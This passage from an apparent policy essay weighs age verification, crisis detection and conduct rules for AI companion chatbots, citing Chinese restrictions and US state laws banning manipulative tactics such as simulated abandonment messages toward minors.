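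Minors are also far more common than users in crisis, so a smaller share of age flags would be wrong. If one user in ten is a minor, an age check that caught 95% of minors and wrongly flagged 1% of adults would be right in 91% of its flags, compared with 12.5% for the equally accurate detector of suicidal planning in the earlier illustration. Among 800 million users, the check would still mistake about 7.2 million adults for minors, but adults can usually prove their age, while users wrongly flagged as in danger would find it much harder to prove they are safe.

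Even a correctly identified minor may not need protection. Most of the teenagers who lose access to a companion would probably have come to no harm, and some used it to practise difficult conversations or explore their identity. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a survey in which more than 20% of minors said they wanted to chat only with AI and not with real people. That is worrying, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot caused their withdrawal or gave them some relief from it.

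Age checks also burden every adult. California's proposed regulations allow facial analysis, government identification or cryptographic methods that reveal only whether someone is a minor, and reject a user's own statement of age. The New York State Senate requires operators to offer at least one method that avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. Even so, someone who wants to discuss a painful secret may be reluctant to scan their face first.

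The case for narrower rules is strongest for adults, since most appear to suffer no lasting harm and some get temporary relief from loneliness. Zhang (2026) argues in *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void* that policymakers should do more to support people who seek comfort from chatbots. Removing a chatbot companion doesn't give the user human company, and it may send them to another app. Just Security notes that smaller Chinese apps kept running after the large platforms closed their custom characters, and that minors can get around age limits by registering with an adult's identity or phone number.

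Rules about a chatbot's conduct can avoid much of this burden. From January 2027, Oregon and Washington will prohibit chatbots from using certain manipulative tactics with minors, such as messages that simulate abandonment. If such bans were extended to adults, harmless users could still turn to chatbots for companionship and would lose very little, since few people benefit from a chatbot that makes them feel guilty for logging off. Nobody would have to decide whether each user's attachment is healthy, either.

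But these rules do little to prevent misuse aimed at other people. The man with the climbing questions is an adult, and he doesn't need a chatbot that acts as a romantic partner, flatters him or remembers him, so one could comply with every law in the table and still write his message.
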